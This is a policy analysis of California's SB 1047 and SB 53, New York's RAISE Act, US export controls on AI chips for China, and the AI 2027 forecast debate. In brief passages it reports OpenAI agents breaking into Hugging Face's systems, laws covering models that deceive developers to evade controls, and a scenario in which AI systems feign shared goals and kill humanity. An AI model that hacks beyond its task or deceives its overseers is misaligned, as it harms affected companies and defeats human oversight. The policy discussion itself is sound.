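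Where a system is used matters a great deal in hiring or medicine but less for weapons, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. SB 1047 also placed its duties on the model's developer and covered only critical harms, so a business that used the model to summarise its email would have had no obligations under it.

SB 53's rules do not depend on the setting either. The two bills differ mainly in liability, audits and the ban on risky releases, so objections to those provisions probably explain the governor's choices better than the reasons he stressed. The experts he consulted may also have changed his mind about thresholds.

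### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047, but Bengio, who had supported it, helped review their draft report. The final version, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill.

In the report, Bommasani and colleagues start from the evidence dilemma. Some experts thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected large-scale harm within months. They therefore favour rules that produce evidence: publication by developers, protection for whistleblowers, testing by outsiders and a system for reporting incidents. They draw on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew their products were dangerous and misled the public about it. They also accept that publication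 alone does not compensate anyone or prevent harm. They call thresholds imperfect but necessary and advise the state to keep them easy to change.

SB 53 follows much of this advice, and its opening findings cite the experts' work. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

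The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, in the form that the governor and legislature agreed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (due January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same compute and revenue figures |
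| Publication | Safety plan and audit report, both redacted | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar, but the framework must describe measures "in detail" |
| Risky releases | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
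| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 also dropped the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and that cloud companies check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model. It kept CalCompute, the earlier bill's new public computing cluster, though the project depends on funding. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

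SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047's large fines required harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer for failing to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. This makes a company's promises binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The law slightly limits this incentive by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

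The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, while the European Union's maximum fine for any provider of a general-purpose model is at least €15 million. The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

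SB 53 also gives whistleblowers less protection than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others, such as an engineer on another team who notices a danger, have only the weaker protection of California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

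### New York's similar retreat

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training compute. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for repeat violations.

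Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of New York's bill with California's text. The legislators resisted, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that they amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and adopted California's revenue test. The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained an office in the state's financial regulator to supervise developers, who will pay for it. California has no comparable office. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that Illinois has enacted a third law and that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

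### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should apply to a company because of its size and activities, regardless of its individual models' properties. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach with the regulation of banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

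This approach covers dangers that a rule about models misses, such as a foreign spy stealing an algorithm, an employee sabotaging the company's security, or a developer running hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Regulators also don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it trains and uses. Spending is also a better trigger than dangerous ability in one respect, because a law that applied only to companies that found dangerous abilities in their models would give them a reason not to look for them.

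A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to companies below the spending threshold, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Private companies don't usually publish their research budgets, so a regulator would need the power to inspect their accounts. The proposal also leaves open what covered companies must do, which could be anything from publishing information to accepting constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

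SB 53 mixes the two approaches. Training compute determines which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern the company as a whole, including its security and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. Their spending test would still cover different companies than California's revenue test. A new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would escape SB 53's main duties, but a $1 billion spending threshold could cover it.

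### What the laws have produced so far

The major developers already had voluntary safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, as stated in the law's findings. The main change for them in January 2026 was that the state could punish them for breaking their commitments. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the allegation has no legal effect unless the state takes it up. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

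The number of incidents companies have reported is not public either. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will produce its first anonymised summary only after 1 January 2027. By that date, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

A more serious gap in SB 53 is that it did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wiener called the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases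 catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

SB 1047 came closer to covering such a case. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and did not require that anyone be hurt. The state would still have had to show that the models were large enough and that the episode increased the risk of a critical harm. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents and widening it with experience, so the gap partly results from their advice. But they also suggested letting agencies widen the definition, and SB 53 leaves that to the legislature.

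In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and public-nuisance law on its title page.

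California has also returned to audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. It requires the existing Government Operations Agency to set standards for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to decide how an organisation qualifies. An earlier draft would have created a new state commission to write the standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

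*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory from January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues judged the two most demanding levels of audit not yet feasible. SB 813's slower approach gives auditors time to develop their methods, but it lets developers decline an assessment. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy in the rest of the United States and abroad. Federal attempts to override state AI laws could still take some of those choices away.

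## American export controls on AI chips for China

California, New York and the European Union can fine developers that do business there, but they have little power over a laboratory in Beijing that stays out of their markets. The United States uses export controls on chips to limit what such laboratories can build. Exporters need a government licence to send listed goods to listed countries or buyers. The stated reasons for the controls have been mainly military. The United States first controlled AI chips as a class in October 2022. It has since tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to writing some of them into law.

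### How the rules score a chip

The controls sort chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. A chip usually performs twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a manufacturer can't lower the score just by quoting a different format. A chip needs a licence for China if its score reaches 4,800, the line that Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains. Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic give these results:

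| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times the line |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times the line |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half |

Tom's Hardware gives the H100 a TPP of only 7,912 because it halves the chip's speed to remove sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. But Nvidia's speed figure of 989 already excludes sparsity. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary of a later rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, is also consistent with the higher score. It equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each.

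### Why Nvidia redesigned its chips

Under the 2022 rule, a chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A large training run splits one model across thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links waste time. Good engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips share less, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

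In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure called performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have sold many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to join together. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, and looser controls cover some chips with lower densities. The 1,600 threshold probably explains why *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the H200 at nine times the permitted maximum.

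Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just below the thresholds for the looser controls, 2,400 and 3.2. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* described Nvidia's new China chips as close to the limits on both measures.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. This helps at inference, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each new piece of text, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 for inference. Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, so it doesn't reflect this advantage, much as thresholds on training compute don't count the compute used for inference.

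### What the early rules were for

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues export licences, said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture chips critical for military advantage. Barring sales only to the Chinese army would not have been enough, because China's policy of military-civil fusion applies commercial technology to military purposes, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

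Chips could still reach Chinese users through other countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country into one of three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while sales to arms-embargoed countries, including China, would generally be refused. Every other country received a quota, which Perkins Coie gives as 790 million TPP. A government could double its country's quota by making certain commitments to the United States. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

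The quotas applied to friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule that set them, saying it would burden American companies and offend dozens of governments by treating them as second-tier. The older license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies remained in force, and BIS repeated in June 2026 that it applied worldwide, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

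### Reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, and linked the decision to talks about China's exports of rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. China then banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) recounts.

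Trump was stricter about Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In autumn 2025 he declined to allow exports of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip for China. IFP had estimated that without any chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that approving the B30A would reduce that ratio to less than four.

In December President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, in exchange for a payment to the government, which he put at 25%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Supporters of the sale could point out that America's best chips would stay at home. Critics replied that the H200 was not obsolete. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented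 clusters still mainly used chips of its generation.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case on licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It had previously presumed that it would refuse these licences. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order and that the Chinese buyer will screen its own cloud customers. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment.

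China may receive up to half as many of each product as American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, which is ten times the basic quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Poland.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre in a third country, so the company is more likely to get a licence for H200s going to Shanghai than to Malaysia.

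Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a company in Beijing.

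*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule BIS published on 19 November 2026, narrows this exemption. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that will provide a Chinese customer with more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to customers from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and to any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

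Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Based on the chip-hours that DeepSeek and Meta reported, a cluster of that size would need about five months to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than four and a half years to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take over ten years at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Under this limit, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips for many commercial uses and smaller training runs, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time.

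The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters or parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Lutnick had judged that chips sent to these countries carried a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese shell companies to have AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it.

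In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. The rule took effect immediately, although companies have 90 days to comply with some provisions. Its effectiveness will depend largely on whether exporters can find out who really owns their customers and who uses the chips.

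### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard the export controls can be to enforce. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts its history, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-headquartered buyers, Alice Huang's holding company transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

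Megaspeed had no customers at that point and had never run a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was nominally a Singapore company. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a business associate of Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies.

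This history raises suspicions, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. Before the November 2026 rule, a genuine Singapore company could legally rent chips to Alibaba if the chips were outside China. If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company, as its critics suspect, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Sending restricted chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal whoever owned Megaspeed. Investigators have not publicly settled whether it was a front, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many chips went to China.

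Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said he had probably become aware around 2025 that this might be happening. He denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said he couldn't be held accountable for where his customers resold them. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no number.

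McGuire, who favours stronger controls, called the answers evasive and concluded that the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia, whether or not the company knew what Megaspeed was doing. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is on a US trade blacklist. Companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the export controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

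### Three bills in the defence package

BIS can withdraw its own rules, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, so members of Congress have proposed three bills that would put some limits into statute.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses remote access. The 18-month ban may be less temporary than it sounds, because Nvidia now releases about one generation of chips a year and Blackwell would probably be two generations old by the time the ban could lapse.

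The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A tracker could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip still in Malaysia, so the remote-access rule would still matter. According to Faisal, Nvidia has announced that cloud companies outside the United States will have to adopt its tracking software.

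McGuire says the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips, would ban exports to China of all of ASML's immersion lithography machines. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, which an earlier draft banned outright. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports that senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill with similar aims in April.

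Congress had not passed any of the three bills by 5 December 2026, but they had a good chance of passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the final text.

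Agreement among leaders may not last, though. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The Chinese government also objects to the new measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

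### The compute gap and the model lag

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites can't give the ratio between the two countries, but it suggests that the controls have had some effect on supply.

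The lag in models is much shorter. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The three-month figure leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. It also depends on what the benchmarks he used, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measure. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability is about twice as long.

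The two findings are easier to reconcile once one considers how fast the frontier moves. Suppose that a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Frontier compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency perhaps threefold, so their product grows about fifteenfold. If a follower has the same methods but r times less compute, its lag in years is

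lag = ln r ÷ ln 15

A site with 7% of the leader's capacity has about one-fourteenth of its compute, which puts it roughly a year behind. The lag is between nine and fourteen months across the range of estimates for efficiency growth, from twofold to sixfold. Even a very large gap in compute therefore puts the follower only about a year behind, as long as it can keep growing as fast as the leader.

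Three months is still less than this calculation predicts, and corresponds to only a twofold gap in compute. This may be partly because Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips abroad instead of relying on chips in China. They can also use distillation, which saves them from repeating some of the leader's work. And American companies use much of their computing power for experiments and for serving customers, rather than putting it all into one training run.

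For this last use, a compute gap matters even if the best models are nearly equal. If two companies have equally good models but one has 14 times the computing power, that company can serve 14 times as many customers or run 14 times as many agents on the same kind of work. IFP argues that this advantage could lead to a larger gap in model quality as AI takes over more of AI research. If so, a benchmark comparison in late 2026 would understate the eventual effect of the compute gap.

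### The case that controls buy time

Supporters of the controls say that China cannot replace the chips it loses. IFP estimated in December 2025 that China would make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and that Huawei had no plans for a chip to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. Chinese factories lack the equipment to make enough advanced processors, and they also lack the fast memory those processors need. Huawei will sell every chip it can make anyway, so an American chip sold to China adds to China's total supply.

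IFP expected that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how well American companies used Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. A Chinese company would have paid about 50% more than an American one for a training cluster of equal power, an expense the state could have subsidised.

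An American lead could help with safety as well as military power. If a dangerous ability appears first in American models, officials have time to prepare for it before Chinese developers catch up, and an American company with a comfortable lead can delay a risky release without falling behind. But both benefits depend on officials and companies using that time. Export controls don't require American developers to test their models or secure them against theft, and a stolen model would erase much of the lead.

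Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases would double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Although Moonshot would benefit if the United States relaxed its rules, its forecast suggests that Chinese chips could not yet replace overseas ones.

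### The case that controls help China's chipmakers

Opponents think this reasoning covers too short a period. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the controls have made limited progress towards constraining Chinese AI but have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese developers used to prefer Nvidia's chips, which had better software and fewer faults, so Huawei had few demanding customers. The controls gave Huawei those customers, along with the money and experience to improve.

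DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also published the code it uses to run its models on these chips, which makes it easier for other companies to switch to them. But inference, the work of answering users' questions, is easier to move to new chips than training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without too many failures. The announcement therefore shows more progress in inference than in training.

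The controls also cost American and allied companies money. Nvidia no longer counts on any revenue from China, which could be one of its largest markets, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from there. Less revenue can mean less research, and a Chinese competitor that grows strong at home may later sell to the rest of the world. In that case the United States would lose both income and influence over foreign data centres.

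The disagreement depends largely on whether manufacturing or demand limits Chinese output. If Huawei can't make more chips because it lacks machines and memory, blocking Nvidia's sales does not help it make more this year, and equipment controls such as those in the MATCH Act matter most. But over five or ten years, profits and guaranteed customers can pay for new factories. Epoch AI's findings suggest that manufacturing is still the main constraint, but they can't establish what the main constraint will be in the 2030s.

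It is unclear how much of China's drive for self-reliance in chips would have happened without the export controls. CSIS describes the drive as long-standing, and Beijing banned the H20 just when Washington had decided to allow it. A government willing to refuse American chips probably would not have let Nvidia keep the market indefinitely. But years of sudden American restrictions gave Beijing a good reason to distrust the supply.

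### Which predictions have been tested

Both sides made predictions that are now partly testable.

| Prediction | Made by | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China will have much less computing power for AI | Supporters | Holds so far: Huawei's large site has about 7% of the largest site's capacity |
| The American lead in models will last | Supporters | It has lasted, but is only about three months on public benchmarks |
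| Selling chips would not slow Chinese chipmaking | Supporters | Barely tested, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s; the ban on the H20 fits it |
| Chinese chips will improve and find customers | Opponents | Holds for inference at DeepSeek; the number of chips is still small |
| American companies will lose the Chinese market | Opponents | Largely true of Nvidia's better chips, though Beijing's bans contributed |
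| Chinese chips will displace American ones elsewhere | Some opponents | Untested |

Supporters of the controls have predicted their effect on chips more accurately than their effect on models. The controls seem to have kept computing power scarce in China, but if they were meant to keep Chinese models far behind, they have failed. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, and they might have caught up or taken the lead. The lag is also short partly because the rules let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy, so it is weak evidence of how well a control that covers renting would work.

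The weight each side's predictions deserve depends on when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects AI to transform military power or research by 2028 has good reason to value a compute advantage now and to worry less about Huawei's factories in 2035. If the important changes are 15 years away, a policy that gains a year or two but creates a strong competitor looks much worse.

The November rule should provide a better test. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its own forecast implies that it now releases a major model about every six months. If the United States does cut off Moonshot's overseas chips and the company still produces a comparable advance by spring 2027, the case for controls will be weaker. A delay until late 2027 or beyond would strengthen the case, unless the delay has another cause.

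## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics: when severe harms would come

The value of most of the rules in dispute, like the value of a lead in chips, depends on when powerful AI will arrive. Two publications from April 2025 are near opposite ends of the debate over timing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did.

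### How AI 2027 reached its dates

The first step was to estimate when AI could do all the programming at a leading laboratory. For this, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks so that it knows how long each one takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write such a curve is

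p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone.

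In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings from one hour, so the predicted date when AI can do a year-long task depends heavily on how one extends the trend.

| Time each doubling takes | Total for 11 doublings | Date reached |
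|---|---|---|
| Always seven months | 77 months | August 2031 |
| Always four months | 44 months | November 2028 |
| Four months at first, then 10% less each time | 27 months | June 2027 |

The scenario depends on growth that speeds up, as in the last row. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this plausible because someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. This assumption is also the most open to attack, because if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 40 months. In August 2026 the forecasters listed this among the "huge weaknesses" of their method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people disagree strongly about whether growth speeds up, and that it is unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough to replace a company's programmers.

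The second step is a feedback loop. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said on a Lawfare podcast that it would start with an AI system as good as the best human coder, but much faster and cheaper, which would make AI researchers considerably more productive. They would build better AI sooner, and that AI would take over more of the research, including the choice of experiments. In the scenario, this loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In one ending, the developers slow down and keep control. In the other, they race on, and AI systems that only pretended to share human goals kill humanity in 2030.

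The AI 2027 forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but they thought a later date more likely than not. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as the date the forecasters expected. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the median dates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2033, and some of the upper ranges ran past 2050. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

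### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but they argue that the effects will come more slowly, because someone has to turn a method into a useful product, people have to start using it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of the cases when doctors used it.

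Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can do little harm until somebody gives it power over something important, and that employers, insurers and regulators can restrict that power as they learn what goes wrong. They therefore favour policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against hacking, over those that keep AI in the hands of a few companies. They do not cover military AI, which they say needs separate analysis.

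The argument works well for harms that come through ordinary use, such as a badly tested controller in a power grid. It works less well for AI 2027's mechanism, which needs only a handful of companies to adopt AI quickly for one kind of work. Those companies build the tools themselves and are eager to use them. Attackers don't wait for approval either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test.

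Both sides have made testable claims. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed trained people at either task, that would count against their view, and so would rapid adoption of unsupervised AI in dangerous settings.

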